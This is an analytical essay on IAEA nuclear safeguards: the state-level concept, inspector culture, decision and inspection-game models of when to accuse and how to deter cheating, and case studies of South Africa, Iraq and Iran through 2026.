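Concerns about the Secretariat's discretion have a strong legal answer, because the state-level concept creates no new rights or obligations. The agency may change only how often and how intensively it uses measures that the state has already accepted. For states without the broader conclusion, the Safeguards Criteria remain the main basis for checks at declared plants. The Secretariat therefore has the most freedom in states with that conclusion, and it generally uses that freedom to inspect them less.

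The Secretariat could still send inspectors to one state far more often without exceeding its legal powers. It acknowledges that the maximum inspection effort allowed for certain types of plant is often much higher than it needs. It has promised to consult a state before changing how it carries out inspections there, but it has not promised to wait for the state's agreement.

Governments have let the concept stand without settling these arguments. In a 2024 resolution, which the IAEA cites in its safeguards report to the 2025 General Conference, they welcomed the 2014 clarifications and noted that the Secretariat would keep the Board informed. The agency has continued to evaluate whole states, including for the results it published in 2026. Hibbs and colleagues include Russians and Americans, who might have been expected to disagree, but they jointly hold that the conclusions are credible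 only if the Secretariat reaches them through a clear, impartial and technically sound procedure. Governments can read a description of that procedure, but they still have to rely on the Secretariat to apply it evenly.

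## What do inspectors and inspected states gain or lose under each approach?

Governments rely on the IAEA's Secretariat to treat them evenly, but the Secretariat depends on them for access and money. Inspectors technically need a country's permission to enter, and Roberts writes that negotiations over arrival and travel schedules delay some visits. A government may also reject an individual inspector, so one known for asking awkward questions risks having fewer countries to work in. A uniform checklist leaves less to negotiate, because inspectors can tell the host that every plant of this type gets the same visit, and nobody has to discuss whether the government is honest.

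The budget has a similar effect. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy coordination at the agency, told Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* that the United States pays about 25% of the regular budget and gives substantial extra funds. Members have mostly held the safeguards budget to zero real growth. Roberts reports that from 1987 to 2010 the material under safeguards grew about fivefold while inspection days stayed roughly constant, so each bomb's worth of material received about a fifth as many inspection days. Managers can easily cost and defend a fixed list of visits, but they find it harder to ask for money to look for something that may not exist. Bytchkov and Carlson add that the agency cannot afford to develop its own new methods and equipment, and gets them through support programmes that member states run.

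Besides looking for military diversion, the agency helps countries build nuclear power programmes and works on safety. Roberts finds it unclear which of these tasks should take priority. Many developing countries value the technical help most, and if the agency accused one of them on thin evidence, it could lose the goodwill of the rest.

A reputation for neutrality is slow to recover once lost. Rauf said that when Mohamed ElBaradei stepped down as Director General in 2009, some governments saw his successor as closer to Washington, and that such perceptions are hard to dispel. He was speaking to a Russian institute, but he also said that the agency's standing had improved considerably under Rafael Grossi. The agency's simplest defence against a charge of bias is to show that it checks every state in the same way.

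### How inspectors learned not to look

These pressures shaped how IAEA staff worked. Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, uses the term "safeguards culture" for the shared assumptions about how staff do the job day to day, whatever the official documents say. Before 1991, staff assumed that no state would deliberately run a secret fuel cycle alongside its declared one, that inspectors should not go on a "witch hunt", and that states would object if the agency used all its powers.

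Rudolf Rometsch, who ran the safeguards department from 1969 to 1978, recalled that the 1970 negotiations over the comprehensive agreement left inspectors with a dogma, almost a taboo, that "looking for clandestine activities was out of the question". Recruitment reinforced this, because member states in effect nominated the inspectors and nobody selected them for their ability to investigate. Many were engineers, who preferred measuring material to speculating about material that might not exist. The agency also barred staff from officially using press reports or foreign intelligence in their decisions, so those who doubted a state's declarations had little evidence to cite.

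Newcomers sometimes found it odd that IAEA inspectors checked only declared material. Roger Howsley, then at British Nuclear Fuels, sat through a week of the agency's safeguards advisory group and asked his director why, since nobody planning a bomb would divert that material. The director tapped him on the head and told him he would eventually understand. Laura Rockwood joined the agency in 1985 and found that even its lawyers thought the agency could not use special inspections to resolve suspicions about undeclared activities.

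Some staff also suspected that if they found a violation, governments or their own leadership would press them to ignore it or delay revealing it. An inspector who believes this has little reason to look hard for violations, since finding one would bring trouble and might change nothing.

Findlay does not think anyone designed the culture. In 1993 Rich Hooper, whom he calls one of the fathers of INFCIRC/153, spent two weeks with a veteran of the agency trying to find out why inspectors had confined themselves to declared material, and concluded that there was no answer. Much of the evidence comes from officials' recollections after Iraq had proved them wrong, and hindsight may have made the old assumptions look more uniform than they were. The habit would have been hard to correct from experience. No major violation had come to light before 1991, and staff took this as evidence that the system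 worked. But because inspectors looked only at declared plants, the record would have been much the same if several states had been cheating.

Since Iraq, the embarrassment of missing a programme has pushed the agency towards investigation. This change also reduced trust. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) complained that specialists had spent a decade rebuilding the safeguards system without explaining it to the member states, whose objections to the state-level concept came to a head that year. Findlay notes that secrecy protects the Secretariat from governments that want to micromanage it, but also makes it harder for supporters to defend. He also thinks nobody knows how far the old assumptions survive, because nobody has surveyed the staff.

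### When should an agency accuse a state?

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) distinguishes two errors, false alarms and missed violations. Any rule for reporting a violation has to trade one off against the other.

Suppose staff put the probability that a state is cheating at p. If they accuse it, they may be wrong, and a false accusation costs F, so the expected cost of accusing is (1 − p) × F. If they say nothing, they may miss a real violation, which costs M, so the expected cost of silence is p × M. Accusing is the better choice when

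p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a false accusation is three times as harmful as a missed violation, the agency should accuse only when the probability of a violation is above 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. The threshold falls to 25% if a missed violation is three times as harmful as a false accusation. If two agencies with these different thresholds both put the probability at 50%, only the one with the lower threshold would accuse, and a critic who saw only their decisions might wrongly conclude that one of them had misread the evidence.

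In the 1980s the agency was close to the first case. A false accusation threatened its access and its neutrality, while a missed violation seemed a remote possibility. After 1991 a missed violation became much more damaging, but a false accusation was no less damaging than before. Military strikes on Iran followed soon after agency reports in both 2025 and 2026. Rauf rejects the inference that the reports were the basis for the strikes, but anyone drafting such a report now has to consider how others might use it.

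A single suspicious finding is not enough to meet even the lower threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 states, a search produced 30 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a state that set off the alarm had a 24% chance of having a programme. An agency that considered a missed violation three times as bad as a false accusation would still narrowly decide against accusing the state. It would be more sensible to ask questions and request a visit, which has much milder consequences than an accusation and would raise or lower the probability that the state has a programme.

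A correct accusation may also do harm. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising a violation can weaken the rules it is meant to uphold. Other governments learn that cheating is more common than they thought, and the cheat's neighbours feel more threatened and may want weapons too. If a correct accusation does harm C, the threshold becomes F ÷ (F + M − C). With F at 1, M at 3 and C at 1, it rises from 25% to 33%. If C is as large as M, the agency should never accuse, however good its evidence. That is an extreme case, but the same reasoning helps explain why officials sometimes prefer to settle a matter quietly.

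Delay also does harm. According to Carlson (2018), a former Australian safeguards official, in *Future Directions in IAEA Safeguards*, inspectors had a specific location to investigate in Iran from 2002, and the violations were soon obvious. The Director General left it to the Board to call them non-compliance, and the Board, hoping for a negotiated settlement, did not do so until late 2005. Carlson believes this delay badly hurt the agency two years later, when Israel discovered the reactor in Syria and bombed it without first reporting it to the agency. In his account, Israel would not risk its security on an uncertain process in Vienna and New York.

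Israel's position shows how much a threatened neighbour's stakes can differ from the agency's. Such a neighbour may regard a missed weapons programme as a threat to its existence and lose little if an accusation proves false, so it might favour acting when the probability of a programme is 5% or lower. When its government presses the Secretariat to act on information that the Secretariat finds unconvincing, the two may agree on how likely the programme is but disagree on how likely it must be to justify action.

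### What states want from inspection, and what they fear

A state that keeps its promises mainly wants proof that its neighbours are doing the same. Carlson points out that many governments were considering nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that without verification even states that opposed such weapons might have felt they needed the option. A compliant state also wants to reassure others with little burden to itself and without revealing unrelated secrets, so routine visits to agreed points suit it well. A suspicious rival cares more about undeclared sites, and would accept considerable disruption in someone else's country to have them searched.

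The conflict is worse when the rival might use what it learns to plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* with two states, one that can arm in secret and another that can watch it and respond by going to war or building up its own forces. Both could avoid the expense of arming and the damage of war by agreeing that the first state will not arm. For the agreement to work, monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or to arm.

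Suppose monitoring must have at least a 50% chance of detecting cheating before the first state is deterred. Suppose also that any access good for more than 40% would show its rival where its air defences and command posts are, and that the rival would then prefer to attack. No level of access satisfies both conditions, so there is no agreement, even though both states would be better off with one. If the danger began only at 70%, any level between 50% and 70% would do. (The percentages are invented.)

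In the model, the obstacle to an agreement is what inspectors would see besides whether the state is arming. If inspections revealed nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow enough access to make detection certain.

How much else inspectors see depends on what they are looking for. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making plutonium or highly enriched uranium with a ban on turning it into weapons. Verifying the first requires visits to a few large plants, often civilian ones, while verifying the second could require visits to many military bases, because weapons work is small in scale and easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. Routine safeguards therefore carry a fairly small risk of exposing unrelated secrets. An investigation is likely to carry a larger one, since undeclared work is often in places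 where the military keeps other secrets, and the same request for access that reassures a neighbour may alarm the host.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in the failed disarmament talks between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose weaknesses in its forces. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements limited large warships, which each side could count using its own spies. Coe and Vaynman also apply the argument to Iraq in the 1990s, where they think Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he expected the United States to use them to overthrow him. Iran has likewise claimed that inspection data could guide attacks on its plants.

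A government's stated fear of spying is weak evidence by itself, because one hiding weapons would say the same thing. Coe and Vaynman's case is stronger where they can show that the same governments accepted inspection once the danger seemed smaller. They explain the 1987 INF Treaty this way, while Wheeler and colleagues credit Gorbachev's growing trust in Reagan. The explanations are compatible, since a leader who trusts the other side expects it to do less harm with what it learns. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the trade-off need not have caused all of that spending, and they chose the cases rather than drawing them at random.

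*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and artificial intelligence can make it easier both to check an agreement and to spy, so improved monitoring sometimes makes agreement harder. An international inspectorate can ease the problem by seeing the sensitive site and telling the rival only whether the inspected state is complying, provided that state believes the inspectors will not pass on anything else they learn.

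### Passing secrets to an agency

A state that intercepts a rival's telephone calls about a hidden plant can publish what it knows, but the rival will then change its telephones. If the state stays silent, nobody acts. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international agency can solve this problem by receiving the intelligence in confidence, analysing it and acting on it without revealing its source. The agency can then send inspectors to the plant and base any public finding on what they see there.

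Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. That fall could have other causes, since the agency also gained wider access and new techniques after 1991. It might also mean that governments had become better at hiding facilities.

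When inspectors rely on information from states, those states gain influence because they choose which tips to pass on. In 2004 the United States and Britain shared what they knew about Libya after secretly negotiating an end to its weapons programme, and the IAEA could begin verifying quickly. Israel shared nothing about Syria before bombing its reactor. A well-informed government can therefore steer inspectors towards its enemies and away from its friends, even if everything it tells them is true.

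Confidentiality also strengthens the complaint, already made in the dispute over the state-level concept, that an accused state cannot examine the evidence against it. Rauf says that suppliers of intelligence often forbid the agency to show it to that state. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the intelligence services and the inspectorate but considers it critical to effective verification. Its importance is hard to dispute when a plant is undeclared, as Tarmiya was.

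### What it takes to deter a cheat

Governments react to being inspected, which ordinary statistical tests do not account for. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore extends the statistical test into a game between an inspector and a party that may choose to cheat. According to *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the best inspection plan ideally induces the inspected party to behave legally. Krieger applied the same standard to the IAEA in a conference presentation, calling safeguards effective if legal behaviour is the state's best strategy.

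In the simplest version, a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is d, the state expects (1 − d) × G − d × L from cheating. It has nothing to gain once

d ≥ G ÷ (G + L).

If a state would lose three times as much from being caught as it would gain from an undetected violation, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. A modest search can therefore deter a state that has a lot to lose, even if inspectors don't find every violation.

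A penalty deters a state less if the state doubts that anyone will impose it. Suppose the penalty is worth three times the gain, but the state sees only a one-in-ten chance of facing it, perhaps because it has an ally with a veto in the Security Council. Its expected loss is then 0.3 times the gain, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 25% to 77%. In the earlier example of a state with several paths to a bomb, a better division of effort raised the chance of detection on the least-watched path from 65% to 75%. Both figures are well above the 25% needed under firm enforcement but below the 77% needed under weak enforcement. Roberts likewise concludes that better technology and more money will not help unless governments decide what to do after the agency finds a violation.

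Detection can also come too late to matter. Carlson describes a dash for the bomb as a race between the cheat and the inspectors. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, model this by letting the operator's gain grow with the time before discovery. In their model, an annual stock-taking always reveals the violation, and the operator can watch the visits in between before deciding when to start. If those visits never miss a violation under way, the operator's best timing gives an expected delay before detection of half a year with one visit a year and a third of a year with two. If the penalty for being caught equals 40% of the gain from a full undetected year, two visits deter the operator but one does not. If the penalty is half that, the inspectors need five visits on the same pattern.

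Unpredictability matters as much as the number of visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the inspected party can count them. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the inspected party behaves legally while any visits remain, but it can cheat safely after the last one.

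If an inspector has three visits to use in twelve months and the penalty for cheating is three times the gain, von Stengel's formula gives about a 30% chance that the visits run out before the final month. A patient cheat would wait for that. If the inspector instead decided at random each month, with a 25% chance of a visit, the average would still be three visits a year, but every month would carry the 25% risk needed to deter cheating. A fixed annual quota is easier to budget for and to explain to governments, but it gives up some deterrence.

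These results assume that a government weighs gains and losses and that somebody can estimate them. A leader who expects an invasion may value a bomb so highly that no feasible inspection would deter him. Inspections can still warn others about such a state, but the warning is useful only if they are prepared to act on it.

### Is uniform checking fairer?

The argument that uniform checking is fairer depends on the idea that similar plants should get similar visits, whoever owns them. Critics of tailored plans also relied on this idea.

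The reply is that inspecting every plant equally concentrates visits in countries with many plants, even if they pose little risk. Suppose one state has 50 reactors and about a 0.1% chance of having a secret weapons programme, while another has a single reactor and a 10% chance. If every reactor gets the same number of visits, the first state receives 98% of them, although the second accounts for 99% of the risk. The first state's openness results in disrupted work at its reactors, and the second state's neighbours get less protection than they would if inspectors allocated visits by risk. Roberts makes a similar complaint about the agency's timeliness goals, which covered hundreds of very low-risk facilities.

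This argument is persuasive for reactors in countries that have given no cause for concern, but it understates the danger of a large nuclear industry. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring, because a secret effort there is more likely to succeed quickly. A country with tonnes of separated plutonium could have a bomb within weeks of deciding to build one, and its good record is weak evidence of how a future government would act. The size of a nuclear industry is therefore a crude but relevant measure of risk.

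Risk-based inspection can be unfair in its own way, because the estimate of risk may reflect how well a government does its paperwork. Roberts notes that rich countries with experienced bureaucracies file complete reports, while poorer ones may leave gaps through inexperience. An analyst looking for inconsistencies would find more in the poorer country's reports even if both countries were equally honest.

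The case for uniform rules of access is stronger than the case for uniform effort. If every state owes inspectors the same access, an unannounced visit doesn't imply that a state is under suspicion, and the agency can still send more inspectors where a theft would be quickest or a secret plant most plausible. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it does this fairly. Roberts found in 2012 that only agency staff and qualified representatives of member states could learn how much the agency spent on inspecting any particular country.

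## What did inspections achieve in South Africa, Iraq and Iran?

Inspectors have looked for nuclear weapons work in South Africa, Iraq and Iran on very different terms. South Africa invited them after dismantling its weapons, and Iraq had to admit them because it lost a war. Iran has negotiated over access since 2003 as a fully sovereign state. Hibbs (2015), in *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards*, considered this unprecedented for such an investigation.

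| | South Africa, from 1991 | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Iran, since 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Safeguards agreement and the government's invitation | Security Council orders | Safeguards agreement, with wider rights that Iran accepted and later withdrew |
| Access | Every site linked to the programme | Any place, though Iraq often obstructed it | Wide in 2003–06 and 2016–21; almost none since early 2026 |
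| Cooperation | High | Poor until late 2002, then extensive | Repeatedly given and withdrawn |
| Main finding | Weapons dismantled; declared uranium consistent with production | Programme destroyed; no sign of revival | Undeclared programme until the early 2000s |
| Left open | Weapons details lost with the records | Whether outsiders would accept the result | Undeclared material from the old programme; the present stock of enriched uranium |

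### South Africa: reconstructing a finished programme

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, but did not mention that it had made weapons from some of that material. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed this in March 1993. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) counts seven devices, while the usual account is six finished and one incomplete. Kelley was an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, so he compares the three cases from experience, but he is not a disinterested outsider.

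The South African government invited the agency to every site connected with the programme, although no Security Council resolution required it to. Kelley explains that the country was in the middle of radical political change and saw compliance as in its own interest.

In South Africa, inspectors had to establish whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium. The enrichment plant had run for years before they saw it, so they used its operating records to compare the uranium-235 that went in with the amounts in the product and the waste. Small errors matter in this calculation. If a plant has left 400 tonnes of waste uranium (a round number for illustration) and the estimate of its uranium-235 content is wrong by 0.01 percentage points, the balance is wrong by 40 kg, which is more than the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The agency concluded that the declared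 amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced, which is a weaker claim than saying that none was missing.

The weapons themselves were harder to check, because South Africa had destroyed most of the parts and records. The IAEA's accountants had no expertise in weapons, so a few specialists reconstructed the programme from visits and interviews. Kelley's first lesson from all three countries is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it. South Africa had destroyed its evidence to disarm, but outsiders then had to rely more on what its former weapons staff told them.

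South Africa was allowed to keep a large stock of highly enriched uranium under ordinary safeguards. Libya, which gave up a secret programme in 2003, was not trusted to keep even a storage cylinder of uranium gas, which the United States removed. Kelley stresses that the IAEA did not make this distinction between the two countries, since a state that complies with its agreement may in principle hold weapon-grade uranium. Other governments decided which states to trust with the material.

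### Iraq: inspection under compulsion

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to open any site to inspectors. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, which it had previously missed. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying away enrichment equipment. In September, officials held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found documents about the weapons programme.

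The inspectors still did most of what the Council had asked. According to Kelley, they removed tonnes of nuclear material, and the programme was gone by the early 1990s. But Iraq hid some of the programme's history for years, even though the inspectors had the right to go anywhere. It did not admit its crash programme to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, prompted the admission by defecting to Jordan.

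A separate body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile inspections, with staff and equipment on loan from governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. American officials said the eavesdropping was meant to help find hidden weapons. But the security units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so tracking them would also reveal information about his security.

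The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, just after the inspectors left, and some of the targets belonged to those units. Critics suspected that the two governments had used knowledge from inspections to select them. That is plausible but hard to prove, since both had other sources of intelligence. The allegations concerned UNSCOM, not the IAEA, but they did lasting damage to the idea that a government could open its security sites to inspectors without helping an enemy. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were paid by the UN.

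### What an empty search proved in 2003

Under threat of an American invasion, Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, and this time it cooperated extensively. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that in three months inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that ElBaradei was wrong. American officials argued that inspectors had missed a huge programme before 1991, and that a failure to find weapons did not show there were none.

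How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to find something. Take two observers who both start by putting the chance of a revived programme at 60%. One thinks that inspectors would have found it 80% of the time, and after a clean result should lower the estimate to 0.12 ÷ 0.52, or 23%. The other thinks that they would have found it only 20% of the time, and should still put the chance at 55%. (The numbers are invented.)

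The optimistic view of the search was better justified for nuclear weapons than for chemical or biological ones. A revived nuclear programme would have needed large plants and specialised equipment, and the IAEA already knew the scientists and the old sites well. Stocks of a chemical or biological agent would have been much easier to hide. In February, Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, told the Council that a document from Iraq suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent was "unaccounted for", but he warned against concluding that it existed. Iraq might have destroyed it without keeping proper records.

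The invasion began on 20 March. The American-led group that searched the country afterwards found no revived nuclear programme. The IAEA had been right, but its finding had not persuaded the US government. Kelley concludes that others may refuse to accept even successful disarmament.

### How Iran's enrichment programme came to light

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants. Governments briefed the IAEA, and a research institute in Washington published satellite photographs of the site at Natanz. ElBaradei visited it in February 2003 and found an enrichment plant under construction. Hibbs credits the discovery to intelligence agencies rather than to the IAEA's own work.

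Until then the agency had never cited Iran for a breach in the 29 years since its safeguards agreement came into force. During the 1990s several states gave the agency information about possible secret work. The agency responded with "transparency visits", which confirmed none of it. Kelley describes these visits as informal arrangements that let both sides avoid a confrontation by calling them voluntary.

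Building Natanz in secret did not by itself break Iran's agreement. The original reporting rule normally required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. Iran did breach the agreement by failing to declare earlier experiments with uranium and plutonium. It also refused at first to let inspectors take samples at a workshop linked to its centrifuges. When it later allowed sampling, inspectors found traces of enriched uranium, although someone had altered the building in the meantime.

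In October 2003, Iran made a deal with Britain, France and Germany to avoid being reported to the Security Council. It suspended enrichment and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol voluntarily. Inspectors visited several suspect locations in 2004, including military ones, and found reprocessing equipment. But Hibbs thinks the most startling discoveries came from Iran's own admissions that it had deceived the agency about converting uranium, testing centrifuges and enriching with lasers. Iran already faced sample results, foreign intelligence and the threat of a referral when it made these admissions, so it is hard to say how voluntary they were.

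By August 2005 the deal was collapsing. Iran removed the IAEA's seals from its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan and restarted work there, and in January 2006 it removed seals at Natanz. The seals were there to verify Iran's voluntary promise to stop work, and Iran had waited for inspectors to install cameras at Isfahan before breaking the seals there. Their removal showed that the suspension was over, but it was not evidence that anyone had diverted uranium. Many governments nevertheless took it as a decisive step towards a weapon.

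The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and asked ElBaradei in February 2006 to report Iran's case to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the Protocol that month. It also argued that only inspectors could determine non-compliance and that they had never used the word. Neither the IAEA nor other states accepted this argument. But Hibbs thinks a prompt finding in 2003 might have strengthened the agency and weakened Iran's later claim to be the victim of a great-power conspiracy.

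### The inquiry into weapons work

Inspectors had also received foreign intelligence suggesting that Iran had worked on the weapon itself, including explosives and a missile warhead. Iran called the documents forgeries. In November 2011 the agency published a detailed account of these "possible military dimensions". This inquiry was harder than checking uranium, because much of the alleged work needed no nuclear material and might have left no evidence except documents, buildings and people's memories.

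One suspected place was a building at Parchin, a military site where Iran was alleged to have tested explosives in a large steel chamber. Iran kept inspectors out for years, and satellite images showed workers altering the site. In September 2015, Iranian staff took samples there while the agency monitored them. The laboratory found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material in the building. The agency also said the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

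In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and it found no credible indications of such work after 2009. The Board closed the matter on 15 December, which cleared the way for the nuclear deal that Iran had reached with six powers in July to take effect.

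The Board closed the inquiry without clearing Iran or punishing it. Iran had denied having a weapons programme, but the agency had concluded otherwise. The governments that wanted the deal had decided that reliable limits on future work mattered more than a full account of work that had apparently stopped.

### The access rules of the 2015 deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67% and to a stock of about 200 kg. Inspectors could enter the Natanz plant every day. The deal also let them monitor Iran's production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium concentrate for 25. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to hide its supply of centrifuge parts and uranium concentrate as well as the plant itself. Inspectors could make these checks routinely, without grounds for suspicion, although Iran was the only state that had to accept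 them.

For undeclared places, the deal kept the Additional Protocol's procedure and added deadlines. The agency had to give written reasons for its concern. If Iran's explanation did not satisfy it, the agency could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree on access or another way of settling the question. If they failed, an eight-member commission had seven days to recommend a solution, and Iran had three days to carry it out, for a total of 24 days.

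A decision required five of the eight votes. The members were Iran, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, so the Western members could outvote Iran even if Russia and China sided with it. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a dispute over access could last much longer, and only the Board could cut it short. However, the agency could not use the procedure to interfere with Iran's military activities, and what counted as interference remained unsettled.

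Critics said that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a site. This objection was fair for computers or equipment for testing explosives, which Iran could remove in a day, but weaker for uranium, because inspectors had found enriched particles in the altered workshop in 2003. As far as is known, the parties never used the full procedure, so nobody knows whether Iran would have obeyed a vote that went against it.

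Hibbs reports that Russian negotiators insisted on a clause saying the deal set no precedent for other states. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. The IAEA could still count the centrifuges at declared plants, but it no longer knew how many Iran was making.

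### Uranium at three undeclared places

The questions about Iran's past returned in 2018, when Israel seized a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. Later that year Israel said publicly that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in 2019. In 2020 they took samples at two other places, Varamin and Marivan, after Iran had kept them out for months. They found particles of processed uranium at all three places.

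Foreign intelligence had supplied a lead, but the agency based its finding on its own samples. It could not tell from the particles how much uranium had been there or where it had gone. In the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of June 2025, Grossi said that Iran had repeatedly given either no answers or answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to sanitise the places. The agency concluded that the places had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. It could not say whether the uranium involved was still outside safeguards.

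On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because of this old material, which dated from about 20 years earlier, and Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over it. Most governments were more worried about the new uranium, enriched to 60%, because it could most quickly become a bomb. Enriching to that level does not in itself breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran had declared this uranium, and inspectors had measured it and kept it under inspection until the bombing.

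Israel attacked the next day. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the finding seemed to begin an escalation that ended in the strikes, and that Iran then attacked the agency politically and accused the Director General of bias. The timing does not show that the finding caused the war, since Israel could hardly have planned a campaign of that size overnight. But the timing did make it easier for Iran to tell its public that inspectors had helped justify the attack.

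### What inspectors lost after June 2025

The strikes lasted until 24 June 2025, and the United States hit three nuclear facilities. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. In July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, the law let Iran's Supreme National Security Council refuse inspections until certain security conditions were met.

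Inspectors regained some access after Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September. By November, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025), inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. They had not visited any of the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board demanded more reporting from Iran, which responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement the same day.

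In early February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect them, and Iran refused. Grossi attended talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its remaining inspections.

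News reports have differed on whether this second war also damaged nuclear sites, partly because the agency changed its account. TRT World's *IAEA reverses stance, confirms damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear site* (2026) reports that on 3 March the agency confirmed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz, a day after saying the site was undamaged. Many later reports also describe the closed sites only as those bombed in 2025, because Iran shut inspectors out of them then.

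The IAEA's June report lists attacks in 2026 on the sites of some nuclear facilities, so nuclear sites were hit in both years. At Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, a structure about 350 metres from the reactor was damaged. A plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, which some reactors use, was severely damaged, though the IAEA does not class it as a nuclear facility. Iran counts 17 waves of strikes on safeguarded sites over the two years, according to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*.

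Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in June 2025, and the agency cancelled its first visit when the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, so it cannot carry out the routine inspection that is due at a declared plant. Iran says the plant was attacked, but inspectors cannot check this. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows that the agency had grown more concerned by November.

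### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against.

The Board had waited 15 months since its finding. In a statement published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that the IAEA's Statute made the report mandatory and that the Board had put it off at successive meetings to give Iran time. The same dispute over whether the Board had to report or could choose to had arisen in 2005, when the wait was about five months. Iran rejected the legal basis of the new resolution.

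The referral has not restored access. It could lead to sanctions, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged this unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. Grossi told the Board's November meeting that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). The agency had by then asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return gradually.

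### Could inspections guide the next attack?

Iran argues that inspectors would reveal which facilities have survived, what they contain and where an attacker should strike next. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would be inconsistent with its essential security. Its ambassador said in November that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic newspaper, reported that a deputy foreign minister had made access to the damaged sites conditional on a permanent end to the war and the fulfilment of Iran's demands.

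Iran has reason to fear disclosing where its uranium is. In November 2025 the IAEA Board asked the Director General to report the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. The United States, which had bombed Iran, sits on the Board and would learn the uranium's location from a full report. Satellites can show vehicles at a tunnel entrance but not what is inside the tunnel.

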